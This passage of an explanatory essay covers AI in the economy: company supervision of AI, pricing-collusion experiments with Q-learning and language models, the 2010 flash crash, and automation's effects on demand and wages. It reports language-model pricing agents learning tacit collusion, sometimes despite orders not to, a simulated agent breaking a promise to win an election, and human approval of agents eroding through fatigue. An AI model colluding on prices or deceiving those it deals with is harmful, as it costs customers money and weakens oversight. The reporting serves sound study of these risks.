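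The people who became supervisors in this way were mainly professional and technical staff, so the study offers little evidence that software is replacing managers. Companies had usually started with a specific problem, such as the hours doctors spend writing up notes, rather than with a general management assistant like the one in Critch's story.

At least one company used a language model to sort customers' questions but not to write the replies, because it couldn't predict exactly what the model would write. Older software sent a fixed answer to each type of question. This arrangement was both flexible and reliable, and the company kept using it. So human control doesn't always put a company at a disadvantage, especially when an unpredictable answer could be expensive.

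Armstrong and Shah also found that employers had a lot of freedom in how they used AI, and that they used it in very different ways. This is weak evidence against the idea that competition will produce the same result whoever is in charge. Competition can take many years to eliminate companies that make worse choices, and these companies were still in the first years of their experiments.

Companies in the study started to discuss AI agents only near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah saw them as a small step beyond older software that clicks through routine office tasks. Companies had adopted that software slowly, partly because the routines kept changing. Agents can handle more variation, but Armstrong and Shah expect this to make overseeing them more demanding, at least where mistakes are serious.

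There were few clear signs that companies were letting human skills decline. Some tools reduced the expertise a job needed, while others required as much or more. But one financial company worried that its staff were working together less. Asking AI what a colleague would probably say saves the colleague's time, but a junior employee may miss a conversation that would have taught her the job.

The number of employees is a poor measure of human control over a company, although companies with very few staff are sometimes treated as an early form of the automated company. WhatsApp had only 55 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014, but people still ran it. A founder who directs a hundred AI agents might have more control over her company than any chief executive with a hundred human employees, who can argue, delay or resign. She would keep that control only while she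 understood what the agents were doing and could refuse their proposals, and employees would have lost their influence whether or not she kept it.

Supervision may also become less effective with practice. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people pay less attention when an agent repeatedly asks them to approve its actions. Long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to judge those actions. The paper argues only that this could happen, and the companies in the MIT study provide no measure of it. If the argument is right, the product manager might keep her job and her power to reject a bad grinder, but approve nearly everything because the last thousand designs were fine.

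## What automated sellers and traders do when they interact

Even if a company's manager fully understands its software, the company may not control what happens in its market, because that also depends on how rivals' software responds. Pricing programs and automated traders have interacted for years, sometimes with results that none of their owners intended.

### Two shops and a price war

Suppose two shops sell similar coffee grinders, which cost each of them $40. Every week, each shop charges either $60 or $70. It sells 100 grinders, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's. Its weekly profit is then:

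| | Rival charges $70 | Rival charges $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $70 | $900 | $600 |
| Shop charges $60 | $1,000 | $800 |

In any single week, a shop earns more by charging $60 than $70, whatever its rival charges. If both therefore charge $60, they earn $800 each, but if both charge $70, as a single owner of the two shops would, they earn $900 each. At $70, customers pay $10 more for a grinder and buy 60 a week instead of 80.

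A shop could earn $1,000 in one week by undercutting a rival that charges $70. But the following week, the rival does better to match the cut than to ignore it. Suppose the cut starts a price war in which both shops charge $60 for two more weeks before going back to $70. The shop that started it earns $2,600 over the three weeks, when it could have earned $2,700 by leaving its price alone. A shop that expects this has no reason to cut, so both shops can keep charging $70 without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

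*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar model in which the price war never ends. With the grinder numbers, a shop would then gain from cutting its price only if it valued a dollar of next week's profit at less than 50 cents today. The shops also need to see each other's prices, because a shop can't retaliate against a cut it hasn't noticed.

### How a program learns not to undercut

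A program can learn the same behaviour without any instructions about price wars. One simple method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,p)$ for every situation $s$ and every price $p$ the program could charge. For the grinder shops, the situation is the prices both have charged in recent weeks. Each entry is an estimate of the profit the shop will make, now and later, if it charges $p$ this week and then always charges the price with the highest entry.

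Most weeks the program charges the price with the highest entry, but now and then it tries another at random. It then observes the profit $\pi$ and the new situation $s'$, and corrects the entry:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far one week's result moves the estimate, and $\delta$ is the value of next week's profit relative to this week's. Take $\delta = 0.9$ and start with both shops charging $70. If the rival never reacted to cuts, the entry for $60 would settle at 10,000 and the entry for $70 at 9,900, so the program would undercut. If every cut started a two-week price war, the entry for $60 would settle at about 8,930 and the entry for $70 at 9,000, so it would not undercut. The program has no concept of a rival or a threat; the entry for $60 is lower in the second case because worse weeks tend to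 follow cuts.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues set Q-learning programs against each other in a standard simulated market. Without communicating, the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. When one program cut its price, a limited period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually rose again. Calvano and colleagues got similar results when they varied the number of sellers, gave them different costs or added uncertainty.

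### The objection that the programs are too slow

Some economists doubt that these programs learn to threaten each other. A program may get stuck at a high price just because it has tried too few alternatives. The learning rule matters too, especially whether the program also learns from what other prices would have earned. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews this unsettled dispute.

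Other learning methods often do compete. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven of them in pairs, not including Q-learning, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended close to the competitive price. But when both programs could learn only from their own profits, they typically took about 600,000 rounds to get there. For shops that changed their prices every hour, that would be 68 years, so customers could pay too much for decades while the programs learned to compete.

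The objection is stronger on the question of whether companies would use such programs at all. Few would pay for software that needs long, expensive training and that a clever rival can exploit. Evidence against the objection comes from petrol stations that bought pricing software and from language models, which need no training in the particular market.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for stations whose pricing behaviour had changed abruptly (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024). Most of the changes they found came around 2017.

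Comparing these stations with the rest could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its profits were about to rise anyway. The researchers therefore used decisions by each brand's headquarters, which affect whether a station adopts the software but depend less on its local circumstances.

In an earlier working paper, Assad reports that the software raised margins by 9 per cent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent if both did. If the software had merely helped stations to predict demand or reduce waste, stations without competitors should have gained too.

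This is the best evidence that the effect occurs outside simulations. It doesn't show how the effect occurs, because the researchers inferred which stations had the software and could not see how it chose prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, also discusses "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which rivals coordinate through a shared supplier. That would be a more familiar problem than two programs learning not to compete with each other.

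The amounts are also modest. If a station made 10 cents on each litre, a 28 per cent increase in that margin would cost drivers another 2.8 cents a litre.

### Language models set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the simulated experiment with GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available, giving each of two companies its own copy. Every round, each copy received its company's costs, sales and profits, both companies' prices from the last 100 rounds, and the plans and insights it had written for itself. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention price wars or matching a rival's prices, or say that the rival was also a machine.

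In this market, each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.47, and the price that maximizes the two companies' combined profit is 1.92. The models reached high prices within 300 rounds. When told in their instructions that a lower price usually sells more, they charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. When reminded instead that profit was important, they charged more, sometimes above 1.92.

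To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the models' plans. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. They then rewound the simulations to earlier rounds, replaced a model's plan with one of these sentences, and had the model set the next price. The new price was substantially higher, so the written plans influenced prices. Economic theory predicts that impatient sellers will cut prices more readily, but telling the models to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference.

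In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, which reasons much better than the now outdated GPT-4. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little under halfway between the competitive level and the maximum. Fish and colleagues also cite research on human managers, which found that those with stronger cognitive skills tend to favour keeping prices high. Better models may therefore be no more likely to compete.

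### Where the collusion breaks down

Real competitors rarely use identical software with identical instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when they differ, using versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
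| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

A language model paired with a Q-learning program also failed to keep prices high. But a large model and a smaller one kept prices nearly as high as two models of equal size did, with the larger one setting the price and the smaller one following. So whether diversity protects customers depends on how the companies' programs differ.

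In Lee's experiment, however, mixing different AI models did not reliably reduce collusion. The experiment used small, cheap models from four developers as sellers, with four sellers in each market and 200 rounds per run. Four copies of Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from colluding, four copies of Gemini 72 per cent, and four copies of DeepSeek 24 per cent. Only the market with one model from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The other mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets made up of the same models.

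Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets, because they undercut it by a few cents. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Retaliation therefore can't fully explain high prices among language models, and some may start high and stay there.

Four copies of GPT's cheapest version, instructed by their owners to maximise profit, raised prices even above the level that a monopolist would choose. So many customers stopped buying that the sellers captured none of the extra profit, whereas owners in the other markets made more money.

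How a company uses a model can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues found that models could keep prices high when they set a price every round after seeing the full record of rivals' prices. Models that worked from summaries and issued a range of prices for 25 rounds at a time moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. When the two kinds of model competed, one sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices could stay above cost.

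Directly ordering AI agents not to collude may not stop them. In an experiment for *Institutional AI* (2026), summarised by Lee, such an order did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement system did. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. *Institutional AI* also cites work in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the same biases in AI shopping agents. Shopping agents with predictable weaknesses could make collusion easier, although better-informed buyers should make it harder.

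Companies have begun to use the technology, including, according to Fish and colleagues, airlines such as Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. But Keppo and colleagues note that these uses are too recent to provide much public data, so nobody yet knows whether language models have raised prices in a real market. The simulations do show that a company can end up charging as if it had colluded, even if it didn't intend to and its software doesn't understand what collusion is.

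### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Automated systems can also produce a result that hardly any of their owners want. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is now called the flash crash. The country's two main market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives 30 September as the date of their main findings, nearly five months after the crash.

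On May 6, 2010, markets were already falling because of fears about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began using a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. The program had no limit on price or speed. It sold much faster than its users might have expected, and buyers could not keep up, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC official (Berman, 2010).

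Offers to buy covered about 100,000 contracts that morning, 15,000 by 2:40, and only 1,000 about four minutes later. The contract's price fell by 5 per cent in roughly five minutes. Yet the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell stayed narrow, which usually indicates a healthy market, so it gave little warning.

The contract began to recover at about 2:45, but the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had systems that paused trading when prices moved too quickly or losses grew too large. The firms could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real, so they traded less or stopped. Each firm's decision to pull back made sense for that firm, but together these decisions removed most of the buyers.

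During the 2010 flash crash, shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent, then 36 per cent a minute later, before rising by more than a quarter in the next five minutes. According to the official findings, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *2010 Market Flash Crash*, over 20,000 trades were made at prices more than 60 per cent away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Shares could sell for a penny because some firms had left placeholder offers in the market at prices they never expected anyone to accept.

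By the end of the day the main indices were down only about 3 per cent. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading in the E-Mini contract, found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. Berman reached a similar view about the stock market, though he found that their programs sold as prices fell and then became much less active. The crash happened because different traders' reactions amplified one another, which did not require any single program to malfunction.

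### How people stopped it and what they changed

The exchange where the E-Mini trades had a system for pausing the market when prices moved too sharply, and it stopped trading for five seconds. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) credits this pause with giving traders time to enter new orders and starting the recovery. CME Group runs the exchange, so it has a reason to praise the system, but the timing supports its claim. The pause did not protect the stock market, where the worst prices came afterwards.

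People then corrected much of the damage by hand. The exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price before the plunge. The SEC reported that the cancellations affected 286 securities.

Existing rules could halt the whole market, but the fall had been too small to trigger them. In June 2010, while investigators were still working out what had happened, the SEC approved a new rule for individual shares in the main index. If a share moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes. These pauses, called circuit breakers, took effect only after an extreme trade had occurred, and a single mistaken trade could set them off.

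The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the replacement, which exchanges introduced in 2013 to block trades too far from a share's recent average price. If a share has averaged $100 over the last five minutes and its limit is 5 per cent, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. The percentage depends on the share and its price. If the price reaches a limit and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

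The rules for the whole market changed too. They now take effect at smaller falls, as the American government's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains:

| Fall in the index in one day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

*The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, reports that the largest swing within one day at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic was 1,904 points, compared with 1,010 in the flash crash, although share prices were also much higher by then. The turbulence lasted longer, but markets kept functioning. This doesn't prove that circuit breakers were the reason, and Berman had warned that price limits treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause.

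Still, people regained the kind of control that matters in an economy nobody runs. They wanted trading at sensible prices, changed the conditions under which programs trade, and largely got it without having to approve each trade or slow the programs to human speed. The five-second pause was automatic, but people had designed it in advance and could change it afterwards.

They also had several advantages. Everyone could see that a large company's shares were worth more than a penny. A few exchanges handled the trading and could stop it with little harm to anyone. Most traders wanted the problem fixed as much as the regulators did.

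Petrol markets have few of these advantages. Drivers may not notice an extra 2.8 cents a litre, and the stations that collect it have no reason to complain. No exchange can pause the market, and finding the increase took a large statistical study. So far, though, even where software has raised prices, drivers can still buy less fuel, a new competitor can open across the road, and a government can change the rules.

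## Whether an economy can run without human workers and human buyers

Drivers can punish an expensive petrol station by going elsewhere only while they have money to spend. Most people get that money from work, and companies get it back when people shop. This suggests a natural limit to automation, because if companies replaced all their workers, hardly anyone could afford their products. Companies would either foresee this and hold back, or go out of business.

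The objection assumes that lost sales would make companies stop automating, and that their customers have to be people. Both assumptions are doubtful.

### Why lost customers might not stop anyone

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also some of its customers. Each company chooses what fraction of its jobs to automate, knowing exactly how layoffs will reduce sales.

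In their illustrative numbers, if a job pays $100 a day, AI does the same work for $30, so the company saves $70. The worker who loses the job makes up $30 of the lost pay from other work or benefits. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 a day in sales. But if seven companies share the market equally, the one that dismissed the worker loses only $5 of that, and its rivals lose the other $30.

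Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest to $100 a day for the hardest. A company acting alone then automates every job for which this cost is below $65, or 65 per cent of them. If the seven companies could decide together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35 per cent. In general, the two fractions are

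$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

where $s$ is the saving per job, $\ell$ the sales the industry loses per job, $N$ the number of companies and $k$ the cost of fitting AI into the hardest job.

In this example, automation adds about $1.60 a day to profit for each original job, but it would add $6.10 if every company stopped at 35 per cent. No company gains by stopping alone, because it would still lose the customers its rivals had laid off. A monopoly would stop at 35 per cent because it would bear the whole loss, so more competition means more automation. If AI costs nothing to install, each of the seven companies automates every job.

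So companies may well destroy some of their own demand, but this doesn't give any one of them a reason to stop.

The size of the loss depends on what happens to the $70 the company saves. In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If they spent half the saving there, as workers would have, the industry would lose no sales, leaving aside the cost of installation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that some excess automation remains even when owners spend money in the industry, presumably because they spend a smaller share of their income there than workers do. The effect also reverses if dismissed workers find better-paid jobs, since each layoff then adds to demand. But displaced workers have tended to have large and lasting losses of income.

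### "The Autofac Era"

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI safety, based a forecast on the missing-customer objection in "The Autofac Era", an informal 2025 essay named after Philip K. Dick's story. Worley expects AI to automate almost all mental work within about three years and almost all physical work a year or two later, but sees about a 70 per cent chance that AI will still lack motives of its own in five years. AI without motives would have no use for anything it could buy, so every purchase would have to begin with a person who wanted something, however many machines carried it out.

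In this future, a successful company might need only one to three people to direct its AI. Some others would work as investors, priests, judges, nannies or expensive chefs, but most people would have no job. Governments would pay everyone a basic income funded by public investments in companies, partly to keep consumers spending and partly to prevent a revolution. The economy would double in size every one to three years, and even people living entirely on these payments would enjoy what now counts as luxury.

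Worley's argument combines two claims, that only people want things and that the economy needs many consumers. The second doesn't follow from the first. Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's 100 units of income and owners receive 40, and automation then moves all 100 to the owners. The owners can't spend it all on food, but they can buy yachts, private hospitals, rockets and more data centres. Factories that made cheap cars would close and others would open. The economy would still have customers, but far fewer.

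Worley replied to critics that a small elite would soon have every comfort it wanted, after which growth would stall or depend on a bubble. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas describes a similar danger from his earlier work, in which demand collapses because the rich already have enough and everyone else has no money. Imas thinks competition for status makes this less likely because, unlike people who want soup, two billionaires who each want the larger yacht can never both be satisfied.

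Owners who don't want to consume can invest, which is also spending. Demand falls short when they leave the money idle. Such a shortfall could cause severe recessions during the transition to an automated economy, especially if workers lose their income faster than owners find new things to buy. But that risk doesn't show that such an economy could never run.

In Worley's forecast, governments pay people partly because people without an income could attack the machines. One critic replied that automated weapons would remove that threat, and the two agreed that this was their main point of disagreement. If the critic is right, people's importance as consumers won't protect their income.

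### Machines with projects of their own

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questions whether buyers need to be human. When a human population grows, the new people work and also want things, so both production and demand increase. Byrnes asks readers to imagine AI systems that want films, cars and smartphones as people do. An economy that kept adding these systems would not run short of customers.

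In a second thought experiment, the machines have no interest in films but want to complete ambitious projects. These might be curing cancer or building quantum computers if their makers chose well, or building paperclip factories the size of galaxies if something went badly wrong. Byrnes argues that this change doesn't affect whether the economy can grow. His example is Jeff Bezos, who spends about $2 billion a year from his Amazon fortune on rockets. If everyone put their spare money into rockets instead of films, the economy would make more rockets and fewer films.

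Someone in the same discussion objected that economists distinguish final purchases, which people want for their own sake, from purchases used to make something else. If every large company suddenly spent all its money on rockets, with no prospect of profit, investors would call it an economic collapse. Byrnes answered with an analogy to slavery. A slave owner counts the slaves' food as a cost of growing wheat, like fuel for a tractor. If the slaves became indentured servants who bought the same food themselves, measured output would rise, even though nobody would grow or eat anything different.

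Byrnes seems right that an economy could run on purchases that no person wants. But the objection is right that the investors would lose. They would see their own money go to something they had not chosen, and they would be right to think something had gone wrong, whatever the accounts showed.

The thought experiments also leave out how machines would get money. AI systems can't own property today, so they spend money that belongs to a person or a company. They could still come to direct a lot of that money. An owner might give a system a goal and a budget and then stop checking what it buys. An automated company might keep reinvesting its revenue in chips and electricity, buying much of both from other automated companies, while its shareholders looked only at the share price.

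### What AI agents did when nobody told them to trade

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI agents develop an economy without being told to. Each of 24 simulated worlds had six identical agents, based on either GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day to keep operating and a little more each time it used its language model, and dropped out when it had none left. Each day brought three cybersecurity puzzles, which gave 14, 22 and 34 units to the agents that solved them. Agents could talk, vote, compete for puzzles and give one another energy, but nobody assigned them roles as buyers or sellers.

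In the 12 main worlds, the agents transferred energy 86 times. Thirty-four of these transfers went to agents that had too little energy for the next day's charge, and 32 of those were large enough to cover it. Agents also made loans and bargained over who would get the puzzles. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for support in an election, won, gave all three puzzles to others, and later admitted breaking the promise.

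Trade depended heavily on the conditions. In a world without puzzles, agents still faced a daily charge and sent 83 messages, but they never transferred energy. In four worlds, Zhang and Shang kept the energy balances but removed the consequences of running out. Those worlds had one transfer, compared with 41 in otherwise matching worlds, although agents kept competing for control of the puzzles. Removing an instruction to survive made much less difference than removing the consequences.

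This partly supports Worley, since agents that needed nothing hardly traded. Bills alone weren't enough to start trade. But the agents in the 12 main worlds had both bills and a way to earn energy, and in ten of those worlds they made transfers without being told to trade. An automated company also has costs, such as electricity and chips, and work that pays for them. It will buy whatever helps it keep going, whether or not it has anything like a desire, so machine demand might grow out of ordinary business.

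The simulated worlds were a long way from a self-sustaining economy. The researchers' software created new energy whenever an agent solved a puzzle, even though no agent needed the solution. The researchers tested only one world without puzzles. The models were also trained on human writing, which is full of loans, elections and broken promises, so the agents may have been imitating people.

### Two economies side by side

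If machines mostly bought from one another, people who had lost their jobs could still work for each other. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which doing so is sometimes the best choice.

Treat humanity as one trader and the machines as another, with a fixed amount of money circulating between them. A dollar that people spend among themselves stays with them, so they can spend it again. A dollar they pay to the machines returns only when the machines buy something from people. If the machines spend a fraction $q$ of their money on human products, people gain in the long run from buying machine products only if a dollar spent on them brings more than

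$$\frac{1+q}{q}$$

times the benefit of a dollar spent among themselves. When the machines spend everything on human products, the benefit has to more than double. When they spend a tenth, it has to be more than 11 times as large. If they buy nothing from people, machine products can't be good enough at any quality, because the money never comes back.

A separate human economy is therefore possible in theory, but people decide what to buy individually, not as a single trader. Someone who buys a cheap machine-made shirt keeps the whole saving and bears almost none of the loss when the money leaves the human economy. The companies that lay off one another's customers have the same problem. People would also need land and energy to produce for themselves, and the machines could outbid them for both. The model also leaves out dividends, which could return money to people even if machines bought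 nothing from them.

### What automation does to pay

People can remain important buyers without being the only ones, provided they still earn enough. Economists study how automation affects earnings with task-based models, which divide production into tasks and ask which of them machines can do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review these models. In a simple version, machines can do a fraction $b$ of all tasks, and only people can do the rest. With $K$ machines and $L$ workers, output is

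$$Y = \left[\, b\left(\frac{K}{b}\right)^{\rho} + (1-b)\left(\frac{L}{1-b}\right)^{\rho}\, \right]^{1/\rho}$$

The machines spread across the tasks they can do, and the workers across the rest. A negative $\rho$ means the tasks depend on one another, so a shortage in one limits the others, as when a factory has plenty of motors but nobody to install them.

In an example with $\rho = -1$, ten machines and one worker, each machine is as productive as the worker at any task it can do. In a competitive market, the wage equals what a little more labour would add to output. The labour share is the part of income that goes to people for their work.

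| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 60% | 5.1 | 4.2 | 82% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation helps workers because they can concentrate on the tasks that are holding everything else back. Once about 70 per cent of tasks are automated, so few of these remain that human labour is no longer scarce. When all tasks are automated, a worker earns exactly what a machine would earn for the same work.

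Trammell and Korinek report that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found the same pattern in 2024 with a similar model fitted to economic data. Wages rose, then fell, and stayed low once machines could do everything. Building more machines can delay the fall. With 100 machines instead of ten, the wage at 90 per cent automation is about 30 instead of 1.2, but at full automation it is still 1.

In most of the cases Trammell and Korinek review, the labour share falls towards zero once machines become good enough substitutes for people. Pascual Restrepo reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about an economy in which computing power can do more and more of the valuable work. Wages are much harder to predict. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages can rise rapidly, because the abundance of machines makes the remaining differences between people and machines valuable. If machines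 are perfect substitutes, wages may stagnate. If production also needs land or some other resource that can't grow, wages may fall towards zero.

Automation may keep creating work for people, as earlier automation created tasks that nobody had imagined, such as web development. Trammell and Korinek accept that new tasks make full automation further away than a list of today's tasks would suggest. But people have a limited set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

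*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that, for now, more automation would raise average wages while lowering the labour share, though wages in some sectors could fall. The same happens in the table between 60 and 70 per cent. Workers can then buy more, but their spending becomes a smaller part of the economy.

### When automation can pay for itself

Workers' savings also help to pay for new machines, so automation that cut wages too quickly could run short of funds. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies when this limit disappears.

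They treat AI and robots as artificial labour, which does work as people do but can be built, owned and multiplied as capital can. Its income goes to its owners. Automation breakaway is the point at which saving from capital and artificial labour can pay for further automation without workers' savings. If $Y_K$ and $Y_A$ are the incomes from capital and artificial labour, $\sigma_K$ and $\sigma_A$ the fractions saved, and $T$ the investment needed to maintain the system and keep automating, breakaway requires

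$$\sigma_K Y_K + \sigma_A Y_A \geq T$$

Here are two invented cases, each with a total income of 100. Owners save 30 per cent of capital income and 50 per cent of artificial-labour income.

| | Before breakaway | After breakaway |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income | 40 | 40 |
| Artificial-labour income | 10 | 40 |
| Human pay | 50 | 20 |
| Saving from capital | 12 | 12 |
| Saving from artificial labour | 5 | 20 |
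| Investment needed | 25 | 30 |
| Needed from workers | 8 | 0 |

In the first case, workers must save 16 per cent of their pay or automation slows down. In the second, owners save 32 and need only 30, so automation could continue even if workers saved nothing. People might still do many tasks at that point, while an economy that had automated nearly every task could still depend on workers' savings.

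The savings also create demand. When owners put 32 units into new machines, they become customers of the companies that build them, even if they want the machines only to make other things.

Breakaway can strengthen while total output falls. Suppose that, in the second case, machines take over some tasks that people did better, and total income drops from 100 to 95. Capital gets 38, artificial labour 46 and workers 11. Owners save 34.4, up from 32. If the investment needed rises to 31, the surplus grows from 2 to 3.4.

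Edhan and Hellman assume a minimum pace of automation, which the economy has to maintain whatever the effect on output. They therefore don't address why anyone would automate tasks that people do better. Real companies would usually have less reason to do this, but they might if taxes on wages made people more expensive than machines, or if they expected the machines to improve.

In the second case, owners still spend 48 of the 80 units they receive on other things, and all of the owners could be human. Breakaway ends the economy's dependence on workers' savings, but whether people stay in charge after that depends partly on who owns the machines and what the owners can decide.

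Edhan and Hellman also look at which jobs would survive. A job needs a person until machines can do all of its essential tasks. Suppose each job has five essential tasks, drawn independently from all the tasks in the economy. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, about 41 per cent of jobs still need a person. At 99 per cent, only about 5 per cent do. Total pay can therefore shrink because fewer people have jobs, even while those who still have them earn as much as before or more. Employment might also look fairly high until automation is well advanced.

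### A richer population with a smaller say

Suppose people direct 95 of an economy's 100 units of spending, and machines direct the other 5. Spending is machine-directed if no person has chosen its purpose, such as an automated company's purchases for its own expansion. Suppose also that human-directed spending grows by 3 per cent a year and machine-directed spending by 25 per cent.

| Year | Human-directed spending | Machine-directed spending | Human share |
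|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 5 | 110 | 15 | 88% |
| 10 | 128 | 47 | 73% |
| 15 | 148 | 142 | 51% |
| 20 | 172 | 434 | 28% |

After 20 years, people spend 81 per cent more than at the start but direct only about 28 per cent of total spending. Their spending never falls, and nobody takes anything from them. Their disempowerment is relative, but it could become absolute if the machines bid up the price of land or energy faster than human spending grew.

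The growth rates are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If machine-directed spending grew by 10 per cent a year instead, people would still direct 84 per cent of the total after 20 years. The starting share of 5 per cent is also invented, since nobody collects statistics on how much spending has no human purpose.

### Pay, consumption and jobs so far

The closest available statistics show little sign that the economy is moving away from human workers and buyers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the American labour share at 60 per cent. Household consumption accounts for roughly two thirds of American GDP. Consumption can exceed pay because households also spend pensions, investment income and government benefits.

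These figures could miss the early stages of disempowerment. National accounts record a new data centre as investment whether a person ordered it for their own purposes or an automated company ordered it to expand. Household consumption also includes purchases that an AI shopping agent chose with very little instruction.

Korinek and colleagues, in a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, calculate what different rates of AI progress could do to the American economy by 2030:

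| Scenario | GDP compared with no AI | Total pay compared with no AI | Labour share | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | 60.0% | 3.8% |
| Modest | +1.6% | +0.6% | 59.4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | +1.4% | 56.1% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | +0.5% | 45.2% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI and income from capital is 81 per cent higher, but workers as a group earn almost exactly the same. Total pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs falls by 31 per cent, while wages in other occupations rise by about a third. Even in the substantial scenario, nearly as much income shifts from labour to capital in four years as shifted in the American economy in the four decades after 1980.

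Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They also leave out a possibility that worries Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, that layoffs reduce spending and so cause more layoffs. Including it could make the extreme scenario worse, at least for a while.

Korinek and colleagues find that the effects on the labour market have been relatively muted so far, even though AI use has grown a lot. But some individual companies have made dramatic cuts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026 and said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. They also report that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025 and that AI was named as a main reason in over half the cases. Some companies may name AI because it looks better than admitting they hired too many people. Korinek and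 colleagues think the effects could stay small or could have barely begun, and that the overall figures fit both explanations equally well.

### Work that people want from people

Imas argues that people will keep paying for human work even if machines can do all of it. His essay begins with Starbucks, which could have automated its coffee-making more than almost any other business. The company tried running its shops with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said details such as handwritten notes on cups persuaded customers to stay longer.

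Imas calls work of this kind the relational sector, because customers pay partly for the person who provides it. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts. These fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas expects the sector to grow for the same reason farming shrank. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because machines made food cheap and people can eat only so much. They spent the rest of their money on other things. If AI makes most products cheap, people may spend what they save on attention from other people.

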